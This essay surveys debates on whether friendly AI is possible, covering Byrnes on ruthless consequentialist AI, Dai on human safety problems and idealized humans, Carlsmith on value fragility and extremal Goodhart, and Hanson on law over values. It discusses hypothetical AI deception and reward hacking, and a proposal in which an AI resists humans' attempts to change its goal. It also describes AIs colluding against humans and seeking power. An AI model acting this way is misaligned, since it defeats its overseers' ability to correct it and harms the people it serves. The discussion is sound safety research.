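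Yampolskiy agrees with Yudkowsky that people should study the problem closely before giving up on it. He also quotes a later remark in which Yudkowsky says that "impossible" can mean either proved impossible from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that," and that he has only ever used it in the second sense. Yampolskiy aims for a proof. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argues that anyone who solved it could handle the easier ones. That is reasonable if the hardest case can be solved, but if it can't, the easier cases may still be solvable, and he leaves most of them for later work.

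Yudkowsky's argument is about whether a friendly mind could exist, which he treated as a separate question from whether people can build one. He allowed that Friendly AI might be beyond human ability for any number of vaguely plausible reasons. He thought it more likely that the problem is solvable but that nobody will get round to solving it in time.

### What kind people establish

Kind people can serve as a counterexample only if some people are kind. Nobody can prove that any particular person is, but a counterexample needs only good enough evidence. Byrnes uses a story to answer the doubt that people behave well only because it benefits them. Alice, a retired hospice nurse, is alone with her dying daughter Beth in a house without phones or cameras, and a blizzard will keep everyone away until after Beth's death. Alice could torture Beth out of curiosity, go and do the dishes, or try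 to make Beth's last hours comfortable, and nobody will ever find out which she chose. Byrnes predicts that more than 90% of Alices would comfort their daughters.

This is a prediction about an imagined case, not an experiment, though few readers will doubt it. The commenter he was arguing with accepted that people care about others for their own sake, but thought this was usually too weak to outweigh other incentives. The commenter added that parents have a special instinct, and that many grown children decide not to look after their parents. These points bear on how common kindness is and how far it can be trusted, including in people with great power, but a single person like Alice is enough for a counterexample.

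Alice shows that one physical system can combine general intelligence with real concern for someone else. The idea of such a mind is therefore not contradictory, and the claim that none can exist is false at the human level of ability. Alice's lack of P does not matter, because the claim she refutes was about F.

Alice is much weaker evidence that anyone could build such a mind. Byrnes calls the human example "highly suggestive but not an airtight proof". He says people may become kind only by growing up with a human body, in a human community, at human speed, and he does not think developers could practically give an AI that upbringing. Her example also does not help anyone prove an AI friendly, since nobody could prove that she is.

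How closely an AI would have to resemble Alice is a further question. Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that expectations about the safety of general AI should draw much more on the only general intelligence that exists, that of animals and especially humans. On that approach, people would compare an AI with a decent person and have no reason to demand a proof that it is friendly. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that a safe AI might need less than Alice has. It argues that people don't have to give AI long-term goals that they would be happy to see it pursue as hard as possible, particularly while its abilities are still intermediate. If so, an AI with rather alien motives could be safe enough to be useful, and copying human kindness would be one option among several.

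### Byrnes on where kindness comes from

Byrnes accepts that people are intelligent and mostly not ruthless, but denies that this is a reason to expect the same of AI. He predicts that unless someone invents new techniques, artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI far more capable than humans) will be a "ruthless sociopath". He means that it will lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its ends, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies.

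Byrnes starts from what such an AI could do, such as run innovative companies for years or invent new fields of science. Actions picked at random would almost never achieve this, so something must explain how the AI finds the ones that do. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI learns to predict what a skilled human would do and then does it. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them.

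An imitator picks up some of people's decency along with their skills, because the people it copies are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes believes that today's language models get almost all their abilities by imitation. A system that searches for whatever achieves its goals has no such source of decency. If its goal is to make a human happy, it will look for the surest way to do that, which might be to drug the human by force. If its training punishes lies, it may learn only that it is bad to get caught lying. Byrnes says this will be familiar to anyone who worked in the 2010s on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. He says these programs are ruthless unless someone goes out of their way to prevent it.

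He then argues that imitation cannot lead to superintelligence, because an imitator cannot get far beyond what humans have already worked out. So either language models will remain imitators and some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence, or developers will find a way to make language models do their own searching. He expects the first, but argues that in both cases the abilities come from consequentialism and the AI will be ruthless by default.

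Humans look like an exception, since they also search for ways to reach their goals. They invented language, science and industry with the same brains they had in the Pleistocene and nobody to copy. Byrnes says they are an exception because evolution gave them social instincts, which make them less ruthless than they would otherwise be.

Two months earlier, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he had described the most important of these instincts, which he calls Approval Reward. When two people are paying attention to each other, each feels good if the other seems pleased and bad if the other seems upset. The same feelings then arise when a person merely imagines what a friend or an idol would think, so people take pride in keeping rules even when nobody is watching. He argues that a robot whose owner secretly rewarded it whenever it seemed to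 follow the rules would instead learn to want the owner to notice it following them. The difference is that the brain's reward responds to a person's thoughts and plans, while the usual rewards in AI respond only to outward behaviour.

The brain mechanism is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says he has not worked out all its details. He thinks language models show something like Approval Reward because they imitate people who have it, but he takes no position on whether it would persist in more powerful models. Reinforcement-learning agents would not have it unless programmers wrote it into the reward, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

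None of this makes friendly AI impossible. Byrnes thinks a way to make a powerful AI that is not ruthless "probably exists", and he is looking for one. He agrees with Yudkowsky that humans show that minds can be kind, and adds that human kindness comes from a particular mechanism that an AI would not have by accident.

### Could human-like learning preserve kindness?

Several readers of the February post thought he had given up on imitation too early. One asked why an AI could not learn the whole process of human invention by imitation, including social instincts. People pursue goals and mostly stay decent, so a good enough copy of a person might do both. Training by reward could then add to its abilities without removing its original human-like goals.

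Byrnes replied that language models are good at imitating a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but cannot imitate the learning in between. He asked readers to picture millions of language models in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new human data. To develop new sciences, as humanity did, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up, so they would need a test of what works, and he argues that this test would in effect become their goal. Over the centuries, what they had learned from people would make up a smaller and smaller share of what they knew, until none of the original niceness was left.

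Another commenter doubted that the niceness has to fade. Developers could keep training the AI's character for as long as it keeps learning. People also interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values, and they notice when success at a smaller goal has led them away from what they care about. An AI that began with good values might learn in the same way. The commenter thought it more than 50% likely that this would produce "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes had asked what such an AI would learn from once it had gone beyond human knowledge, and the commenter admitted to not having finished thinking about that. Neither could point to a system that had learned this way for long enough to settle the question.

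Another objection was that developers might not need to understand human kindness to reproduce it. Evolution favoured people who seemed like good allies, and most people came to care about their friends because pretending to care is hard work and others are good at detecting it. If developers also select for AIs that seem like good allies, those AIs might come to care too, and developers could watch them far more closely than people watch one another. Byrnes replied that lying tires most people because they dislike it, not because it is hard to keep track of two stories. He also thought the comparison with evolution was misplaced. Evolution selected the brain's reward system, and each person then learned to care through that system. AI developers normally write the reward themselves, so nothing selects for a reward that produces kindness.

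That reply describes normal practice, and developers could change it. A commenter also asked why imitation and consequentialism should be the only two routes to great ability. Byrnes answered that if another plausible route existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is a reasonable guess from someone who knows the field, but much of his confidence depends on it. His claim that language models cannot get far beyond human knowledge was also about the models of early 2026.

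He did say what would count against his view. He would definitely be confused if a company trained an AI by reward alone, with no human text to imitate, and the AI turned out not to be a psychopath. He would probably be confused if heavy training by reward turned a model's written reasoning into strings no human could recognise as language, and the model still behaved decently.

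## The view that humans are unsafe too

Yudkowsky and Byrnes treat kind people as evidence that a mind can be kind. The computer engineer Wei Dai doubts that people would stay safe in the conditions advanced AI could create. In a 2018 forum post, he argued that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in humans, which he called human safety problems. He concluded that AI designers should stop taking human safety for granted, and that they may have a chance to build something safer than a human. Yampolskiy also thinks humans are unsafe, but he concludes that people cannot make a superintelligence safe.

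His warning is partly about proofs that assume a team of humans is safe, then show that it stays safe each time it trains a more powerful AI and adds it to the team. The sorting proof works the same way. But nobody has shown that the team is safe at the start, and without that, even flawless proofs about every later step would not show that the final team is safe.

Dai also asked designers to consider whether their methods make people less safe. For example, an AI that does whatever its user asks could give someone enormous power overnight. But he saw opportunities to transfer power from "probably unsafe humans" to new AIs designed from the beginning to be safe, or to use AI to support people's existing safety mechanisms, such as moral and philosophical reflection. Transferring power would require a standard of safety that doesn't come from copying people.

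### Human safety problems

Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a page of notes on the idea, quotes Dai's comparison of a person with "a really badly designed AI". Nobody understands such an AI's architecture, its code is tangled and full of security holes, and it has no idea what its final values are. It is "safe" only in that it has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs. A respected doctor, for instance, may have behaved well for thirty years, but always with ordinary patients and temptations, and with colleagues who could object.

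The narrow range matters because of distributional shift, which occurs when a mind faces situations different from those in which it was formed or tested. Issawiki gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and may behave dangerously in an office. Dai once thought of human failings as something like software bugs, which appear in rare cases. He came to think that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, surrounded by a lot of bad behaviour. A long record of good conduct would be a fair guide to what someone will do in a new situation if failings were rare bugs, but on Dai's later view it is a poor guide outside that region.

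Dai illustrated the problem with a computer game. Suppose a player discovers that a game running on a very powerful computer has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut it down? Does it help to save the game first, even with no intention of resuming it? What if the player can't save it but could recreate the same creatures from a seed number, or if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game across the galaxy? Does the player owe them happier lives than they would otherwise have? Moral instincts developed among people and animals that nobody could save, copy or restart, so Dai sees no reason to trust them here. Never shutting the game down isn't a safe answer either, because keeping it running could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

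Explicit principles can fail in strange cases too. One commenter answered most of these questions with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes irreversibly destroying unique knowledge and experience because this deprives the rest of society of them. On this view, the player may stop the game after saving it, as long as there is some chance of resuming it. Dai replied by imagining a universe with only two isolated computers, each containing one creature. One creature can earn a small reward by pressing a button that blows up the other computer. The principle seems to permit this, because the creature loses no knowledge it ever had access to. The commenter answered that the principle made sense in many cases but was not meant to cover every imaginable one. That is a fair defence of a rule of thumb, but it does not explain how to recognise the cases where the rule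 fails.

Manipulation exploits such failures on purpose. Researchers can make an image classifier fail with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered in ways a person would hardly notice. Dai thinks the human equivalents probably include arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai also asked how to stop "aligned" AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values. For example, an assistant that keeps searching for whatever its user likes best might find something that exploits a weakness in the user's judgement.

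Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seems. People can reason explicitly and have some idea of what they don't know, so they should be able to notice when their quick judgements are unreliable. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures very close to the ones they trained on. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning check each other, but said that both can be wrong in the same direction, and that sometimes one is so confident that it overrides the other. He suggested that people had already exploited such weaknesses in Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults, and he doubted that the check would hold against a much stronger manipulator. Shah agreed on balance that misleading arguments of this kind are likely. Still, his evidence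 is evidence against the idea that human judgement works only in a very narrow range of conditions, since people who evolved in small bands now run hospitals and cities.

People can also be unsafe because they are confused about their own values. Many give answers that are hard to reconcile across variants of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it and kills one. An AI told to do what such a person values would have no definite instruction to follow, even without any manipulation. It may be sensible for the AI to wait for the person to decide, but in a case like the computer game, waiting is also a choice.

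In November 2025 Dai published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of AI problems he has tried to make easier to understand. One is "Power corrupts (or reveals)", which he treats as a kind of distributional shift. AI might give people power over space colonies or vast virtual worlds, which might corrupt their values or reveal the values they already had. If power corrupts, an AI could try to preserve the values people had before they gained it. But if power reveals people's existing values, they had behaved well partly because they were weak, and an AI that learned from that behaviour could be badly misled.

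Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He questioned what the comparison with machine learning added, because the problems differ in detail and so do the available solutions. Dai's remedy partly supports this point, since it changes whose judgement the AI ultimately follows rather than trying to retrain people.

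### Idealized humans

Dai's remedy depends on idealized humans, who are safer than actual ones largely because they live in better conditions. His example is a person uploaded to a computer (a whole-brain emulation), who lives with others in a familiar and supportive virtual environment. Nobody forces these people into strange situations before they are ready, and powerful agents outside cannot manipulate them. The proposal has four steps:

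1. Designers give the AI a final goal that refers to what a group of idealized humans would settle on after reflection.
2. The AI cannot simply simulate those people and read off the answer, because that would take too much computation.
3. Designers therefore give it a hint that, for now, it can serve its final goal by learning from actual humans, for example by imitating them or inferring their values.
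4. If the actual humans become corrupted, the AI may eventually be powerful enough to stop depending on them and work out what to do directly from its final goal.

The AI would treat actual people as evidence about the idealized ones. Unlike an AI whose final goal was to please actual people, it would therefore have a reason to discount them when they became unreliable.

One commenter suggested building this with a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to the results of computations it has not finished. The program would slowly run the simulation of idealized humans while receiving reports of what real people say. It could then learn how well the reports predict the simulation and estimate what the idealized humans will eventually conclude.

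In Shah's first summary of the proposal, the AI would ignore real people once they began to contradict one another a lot. Dai thought this was too late, since everyone might be corrupted in the same direction. In Dai's view, the AI should start working out what the idealized humans would say as soon as it can. In the meantime, it should protect itself from real humans and resist any attempt they make to change its final goal.

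That resistance is a serious risk if designers have described the idealized humans wrongly, because the AI might treat their attempt to fix the mistake as an attack by corrupted people. They would have to get the description right the first time, even though the proposal exists because human judgement is unreliable.

Idealization might also go wrong. The emulations might be inaccurate and make worse decisions than the real people would. Christiano mentioned two other possibilities that people had raised. Idealized humans might conclude that they are living in a simulation and so behave differently, or they might favour themselves over the real humans outside. Dai's worry about power applies here too. If the idealized humans knew that a superintelligence would act on their conclusions, they would know they had more power than any ruler in history.

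### Instinct, experience and training

A commenter posting as cousin_it rejected Dai's trust in reflection, arguing that it can lead people almost anywhere and that low-level instincts are the safety check. For example, someone's grand theory of society may require killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, while they instinctively feel that so much killing is wrong. Dai replied that instincts have no relevant experience to draw on in the computer game. He later wrote that instinct and reasoning should check each other. This seems better than trusting either alone, though it does not help when both are wrong.

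Shah doubted that idealized humans would judge well about situations they had not experienced. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it himself. People in a safe and supportive environment might never learn what Hitchens learned. Real circumstances would be a distributional shift for them, so real people in those circumstances might deserve more trust. Christiano and Dai replied that idealized humans could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views, once they found a safe way to do so. Shah accepted this and withdrew the claim that he would trust real people more.

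Shah also doubted that an AI could outdo people at working out what is good, since thousands of years of effort have produced little consensus. Dai replied that this effort had used a tiny fraction of the computation the universe could do. He also thought people had put little effort into the separate problem of explaining what doing philosophy consists of. An AI that had learned to do philosophy could work out for itself what is good, and Dai suggested that this might be even safer than relying on idealized humans. The idea depends on someone solving that problem before others build a dangerous AI, and he doubted there would be enough time.

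Shah hoped instead to train the people who supervise AI until they no longer had human safety problems. Each AI would have its own highly trained supervisors, and would learn from them to consider whether humans are ready for a technology before handing it over. Dai asked whether the supervisors would have to stop people without the same training from running an AI, and Shah thought they probably would. Dai objected that this position could easily corrupt the supervisors, and that it would be hard to find training that reliably prevented this. Shah agreed that this might be a problem but was not sure it ruled the plan out. Limiting the supervisors' power might help where training failed.

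Even perfect supervisors would solve only part of the problem, because Christiano's method, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), involves users as well as supervisors. In IDA, a supervisor answers hard questions with help from copies of an AI. Developers train a new AI to give similar answers by itself, and the supervisor then repeats the process with copies of the new one. Developers can choose and train the supervisors, but the finished AI has to help its users get what they "really" want, and a trained supervisor cannot replace the user. For users, Christiano suggested research into what corrupts human values, AI that is better at helping people clarify what they want, and default settings that protect them from manipulative technology.

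Christiano compared the two roles to an engineer at Google and a visitor to its website. Dai pointed out that Google's AI would not tell a customer, Alice, how to hack into a bank, and that Alice could not modify the AI or shut it down. He thought "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" described the AI better than any term implying that she could correct it. Alice's safety would then depend partly on Google's motives, and Christiano had already said that imperfect motives at the company would make the AI imperfect.

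### Does friendliness depend on needing other people?

A LessWrong commenter quoted on Issawiki suspects that human friendliness is "in large part instrumental", a way of cooperating with people of similar power, and that it often breaks down when someone gains a lot of power. If so, an AI that faithfully imitated a typical person would become unfriendly as it grew more powerful, even if nobody manipulated it and it never improved itself. This is close to Dai's suggestion that power may reveal what people are like.

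Whether an imitator would behave this way depends on what it learns. Suppose an office worker is polite to colleagues only because he needs their help. One AI might learn politeness as a habit and stay polite even after it no longer needed anyone. Another might learn his rule of being polite to people he needs, and become rude or worse once it could manage alone. Both would behave the same way in an ordinary office, so testing them there would not reveal the difference. If the commenter is right about people, the AI that copied the worker more exactly would be more dangerous.

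The premise may be too strong, however. In Byrnes's story, a hospice nurse named Alice has complete power over her dying daughter and nothing to gain from comforting her. Many people also care a little about strangers and animals who can do nothing for them. Rulers may also be a misleading sample, because ruthless people may be more likely to seek power. Studies of human conduct can help, but no experiment can give a volunteer anything like the power of a superintelligence.

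According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, Christiano has argued that AI could plausibly be at least somewhat nice to people, much as people are somewhat nice to animals. One commenter on that question guessed that an AI built on a language model would by default be roughly as kind as humans, who build nature reserves. Another expected competition between AIs to remove such kindness as wasteful, and warned that a weak concern for people would not protect them from stronger aims that conflict with it. The comparison with animals is also not very comforting, because humans built factory farms.

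Copying the instincts behind human kindness as well as the behaviour might not be enough either. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers the possibility that honesty and helpfulness depend on a balance of power that would not exist between people and a superintelligence. Byrnes's theory of Approval Reward gives some reason for hope, because people who take pride in keeping rules may keep them even when they no longer benefit. But that pride depends on whose approval they care about, and a ruler surrounded by flatterers can get approval for almost anything.

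A mind unlike ours might not avoid the problem. *Niceness is unnatural* suggests that a slightly different type of power might corrupt an alien mind in a slightly different way, which nobody would know to guard against. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more hopeful about alien motives, and compares them to image classifiers that make mistakes humans wouldn't but are reliable enough to use. It still describes relying on such motives to keep a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power over humans as extremely dangerous.

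An AI that stays kind when it no longer needs anyone is a clear enough target, even if human friendliness depends on needing other people.

### Dai's concerns in 2025

By November 2025 Dai was also worried that people in charge of AI would not recognise problems like these. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* distinguishes problems that company leaders and governments understand from those they don't. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while a problem they understand looks unsolved, but they may well deploy one despite a problem they don't understand. Work on the problems that leaders understand can therefore do harm by bringing powerful AI sooner. In the same month he listed "provable" safety, coherent extrapolated volition and IDA among the ideas he sees problems with.

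One reader of *Problems I've tried to legibilize* wanted a clear account of how each problem could lead to catastrophe even if the AI was aligned in the ordinary sense. The reader argued that the longer a problem goes without such an account, the less likely it is to matter. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it works less well for human safety problems if people misjudge unfamiliar situations, because they might not recognise the catastrophe in advance.

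Dai preferred to pause or stop AI development, and making AI better at philosophy was part of his second plan. He warned that it would be much easier to make an AI look good at philosophy than to make it good, which could give people a false sense of security. Another commenter wanted to spread control of AI more widely, arguing that concentrated power works against morality. Dai thought this would make almost every problem on his list worse. He blamed market pressure more than concentrated power, and was unsure whether concentrated power is good or bad in itself.

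## The view that safety rests on limits to power

Dai and his readers disagreed about whether spreading control of AI more widely would help. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a reason to think that how much power a mind holds matters at least as much as its values. He applied a common argument for fearing AI to people. If a mind can't be trusted with the future unless its values are exactly right, then almost no human can be trusted with it either. Yet people mostly manage to live together, and he thinks this is partly because none of them can do whatever they like with the world.

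The "atheism" in the title means a lack of trust. Yudkowsky doesn't trust God or AI to make the future good. He places some trust in human hearts, which a deeper atheist would not do.

### The fragility of value

The argument starts from Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. Leaving out a single value could ruin it. Without boredom, people might replay one superb experience forever. If they no longer cared about contact with reality, they might spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. A civilisation without consciousness might go on making discoveries with nobody to enjoy them. According to Carlsmith, many readers draw the broader lesson that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values tends to produce something worthless.

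He also reports an objection from the researcher Katja Grace, who points out that the error in these examples is leaving something out entirely. A face without a nose hardly looks human, but programs that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Similarly, an AI that learns human values imperfectly might not leave one out entirely.

Yudkowsky now puts less weight on near misses. Carlsmith's later essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky says that current technology is too poor to come that close. He worries more that an AI will get some values roughly right in training, but that its favorite outcomes will be far from anything its makers hoped for.

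### Extremal Goodhart

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In one form of this, called extremal Goodhart, two measures that match in ordinary cases diverge when someone pushes one to an extreme.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give a simple example in which two trains are approaching a junction and an AI controls the switches. Turning one train only causes a delay, but turning both makes them crash.

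| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

An inspector who checked only the first three outcomes would find that the AI and people agree perfectly. If those were the only options, the AI would send both trains straight on, as people want, but it prefers the crash when all four are available.

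The problem can stay hidden while the AI is weak. Suppose that before the AI acts, the crash has a probability of 1% and each other outcome 33%. In one model that Cross and colleagues describe, the AI multiplies each probability by e^(kg), where g is the value it gives the outcome and k is its power, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At k = 0 nothing changes, and the average value to people is 0.66. It rises to about 0.79 at k = 5 and 0.81 at k = 10, because the AI avoids pointless turns, so someone who stopped measuring there would see only improvement. But it falls to about 0.16 at k = 50 and 0.001 at k = 100, as the crash becomes almost certain.

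Something similar happens in language models, which developers often train against a learned score that stands in for human judgement. If longer answers were always better in the examples used to learn the score, it may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that quality first rose and then fell as optimization against such a score grew stronger, and named extremal Goodhart as the probable main cause.

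Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard none of a finite number of outcomes as perfect, a single disagreement between an AI's values and theirs can be enough to allow the worst case. The AI only has to give its highest rating to the outcome people like least. If people regard some outcomes as perfect, and distinguish at least three levels of value overall, the worst case requires the AI to misjudge all the perfect outcomes and at least one more. The minimum number of mistakes therefore rises with the number of perfect outcomes. With 99 perfect outcomes out of 1,000, it is 100.

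These theorems establish that disastrous near misses exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural near misses to turn out well if the match is close. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme amounts of real value, optimizing the measure harder first becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a case in which the measure and the goal stop being correlated but the goal keeps improving. So Carlsmith is right that the argument for fragility is not conclusive, and that someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

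### From AI to other people

This argument applies to any two sets of values that differ slightly, so it covers people as well as machines. Carlsmith objects that nobody has stated how small a difference must be before it stops mattering. Under the theorem about finite worlds, two people could agree about 999,999 futures out of a million, and one could still bring about the future the other considers worst, if that was the one they disagreed about.

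Real disagreements make this less fanciful. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe of blissful people in experience machines, which is one of the futures Yudkowsky describes as ruined. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care mainly about suffering. Both would support most hospitals, but if they controlled the universe, the classical utilitarian might fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarian might empty it. Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. A passenger can take any of the lines between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs.

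Thinking harder may not settle these differences. Nate Soares of MIRI has predicted that the first artificial minds will be a tangle of parts, and that their final goals will depend on the details of how they resolve their own contradictions. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects false beliefs but does not correct goals in the same way. Carlsmith asks why the same would not apply to humans, whose minds are also tangled. Even classical utilitarians might split into factions over which pleasure is best. And many people mostly want good things for themselves and their families, which is enough to set them at odds even without philosophical disagreements.

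The argument also applies to one's own future self, since reading a book, falling in love or even having indigestion may change someone a little. If tiny differences in values ruin everything, the only safe dictator would be oneself as one is now, and only for a moment.

Carlsmith does not believe this, and says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many humans would do much better with the universe than a "paperclipper", the stock example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. He follows the argument this far because its premises lead there unless someone changes or adds to them.

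How bad another person's rule would be also depends on which outcomes are possible. Cross and colleagues consider agents that care about all the same things but weigh them differently. Suppose Maya values adventure twice as much as comfort, and Tom values comfort twice as much as adventure. If they have ten units to divide between the two, Maya as ruler would choose ten of adventure and no comfort. Tom would score this 10, compared with 20 for his own ideal. But suppose the possible combinations lie on a curve where the squares of the two amounts add up to 100, so that each extra unit of one means giving up more and more of the other. Maya would then choose about 8.9 of adventure and 4.5 of comfort. Tom would get about 17.9 out of a possible 22.4, or 80% of his ideal, so even a dictator with different priorities can be survivable.

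### Ways out of the argument

Some hope that people would converge on similar values if they reflected long enough. Humans share bodies, genes and kinds of upbringing that an AI lacks, so it is reasonable to expect two humans to agree more than a human and an AI would. Carlsmith accepts this similarity but calls robust convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Coherent extrapolated volition depends heavily on such convergence.

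People might also be satisfied with limited resources. Someone who wants a home, good health and the company of friends needs only a tiny part of the universe, and loses little if a stranger does something odd with the rest. Carlsmith objects that this is another empirical guess, since people may want more as their resources grow. He also asks whether engineers could give an AI similarly limited wants. If they could, such wants would make AIs safer too, and would not be a special reason to trust humans.

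The remaining response is to deny that anyone has to optimize without limit. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove results along these lines for AIs that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe because causing a catastrophe takes skill. For example, an untrained humanoid robot would just fall over, while a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. They also prove that limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces something valuable.

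The right limit can be hard to find. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a "quantilizer", which chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary options instead of always taking the best one. In the railway example with the 1% chance of a crash, a quantilizer that chose from the top 20% would cause a crash one time in twenty and otherwise send both trains straight on. The average value to people would be 0.855, better than at any of the powers listed above. But a quantilizer that chose from the top 1% would crash the trains every time. Whoever sets the limit therefore needs some idea of how common the disasters are. A competitor may also decide not to set a limit.

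### Peace without shared values

Carlsmith thinks the argument, when applied to other people, looks less like a story about values and more like one about the balance of power. People have never all wanted the same things. They may or may not enjoy life under one another as superintelligent dictators, but living together now involves "a heavy dose of not having to find out". Courts, elections, rival employers and the option of moving away all limit the damage that a person with bad values can do. Shared norms help too, but people don't require proof that their neighbours are benevolent.

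The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (October 2009). About two dozen experts at a workshop had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, but Hanson thought law mattered more. People forced to emigrate, he argued, would look for a country with people they like, cheap goods, work that suits their skills, and protection from theft and violence, rather than choose by how its citizens answer surveys about values. So he wanted robots to be capable and law-abiding, whatever else they cared about. Once robots became far more capable than people, humans would be like pensioners who retire abroad. They would have little to sell, but could live well on their savings as long as the law protected their property.

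Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written that a powerful AI with the wrong values would probably bring disaster. Hanson argued that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, speak and behave very differently, as long as they have enough in common to use these methods. Similar tastes can even cause trouble, because two people who both want a house by the sea will bid against each other, while someone who prefers mountains won't compete with them. He did not deny that robots' values would matter or that people might have something to fear from robots. He advised mixing humans and robots so that alliances form across the two groups, and using the same institutions to keep peace within each group as between them.

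If robots rely on the same property law as humans to live with one another, robbing humans would weaken a protection the robots need. But powerful groups have often upheld the law for their own members and denied it to everyone else, as European settlers did when they enforced property rights on land they had taken from its inhabitants. Hanson mentions that most horses were no longer worth their upkeep after cars arrived. He is counting on savings and legal rights to protect people, and horses had neither.

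Readers of the 2009 post raised two further difficulties. One argued that a law of this kind must include effective ways to prevent centralised power, since a sole ruler could ignore the rest of it. Another saw no reason why engineers who could build robots that value obeying the law should not give them other good values too. Hanson could answer that incentives would make robots obey the law whatever their values, but incentives work only while someone can punish a robot that breaks it.

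### When the balance fails

Advanced AI might make that impossible. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is a large part of the problem, so treating the problem as a matter of power is not much comfort. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also warn that AI developments could upset the balance of power between states and make war between great powers more likely.

Some people expect there to be many AIs with different values and find this reassuring. Carlsmith asks what those values would be. If one AI wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, they may reach a deal that leaves humans out, because humans would have nothing to offer them and no way to resist. If human values are a very small fraction of possible values, adding more AIs that nobody has designed to share them does little to raise the chance that one will. He concludes that agents with good values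 need enough power to protect those values, but don't need to rule. In a later talk, Carlsmith considered whether good values might lose to more ruthless competitors even after people solve the technical problem of alignment.

One reader accepted that people might fare badly if every powerful agent were indifferent to them, but denied that each additional agent with different values makes things worse. If each one did, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, since every newcomer has somewhat different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet the reader doubted that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. The reader was equally doubtful that 8 billion humans would be harmed by living alongside 8 billion AIs that were each slightly smarter than a human and together held 90% of the power.

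This is a good objection to the claim that different values are harmful in themselves. A newcomer may also be a customer, an inventor or a friend, and a smaller share of a much richer world can be worth more. The comparison with AI is weaker because new people arrive as babies, depend on others for years and grow up inside the society they join. They also can't make a thousand copies of themselves overnight. The reader allowed that things could end badly if the AIs were warlike, were not part of human culture or naturally sided together against humans, and those are the possibilities that worry people.

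Another reader questioned whether human survival was the right test. The reader did not think the extinction of the Neanderthals was much evidence that the world had become less valuable, and cared instead about whether some beings remained who wanted to increase welfare and were able to. Such a future without humans might be good by some standards, but an AI that brought it about would not be Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense, which requires benefit to humanity.

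### Safe among equals or safe with total power

"Friendly" can describe two targets. A mind may be friendly enough to share a society with, meaning that others can live alongside it as long as they can resist it, correct it or leave. Or it may be safe with total power, meaning that things would go well even if nobody could ever stop it.

Human behaviour is evidence only about how people act when they share a society. Billions of people are good enough neighbours, but no human has held total power over the future, so good conduct in ordinary life cannot show that anyone would be safe with such power. The record of rulers with far less power is not encouraging, and Dai's worry that power corrupts is another reason for doubt. Byrnes's example of a hospice nurse is evidence that a mind can be kind, but not that she should be given total power.

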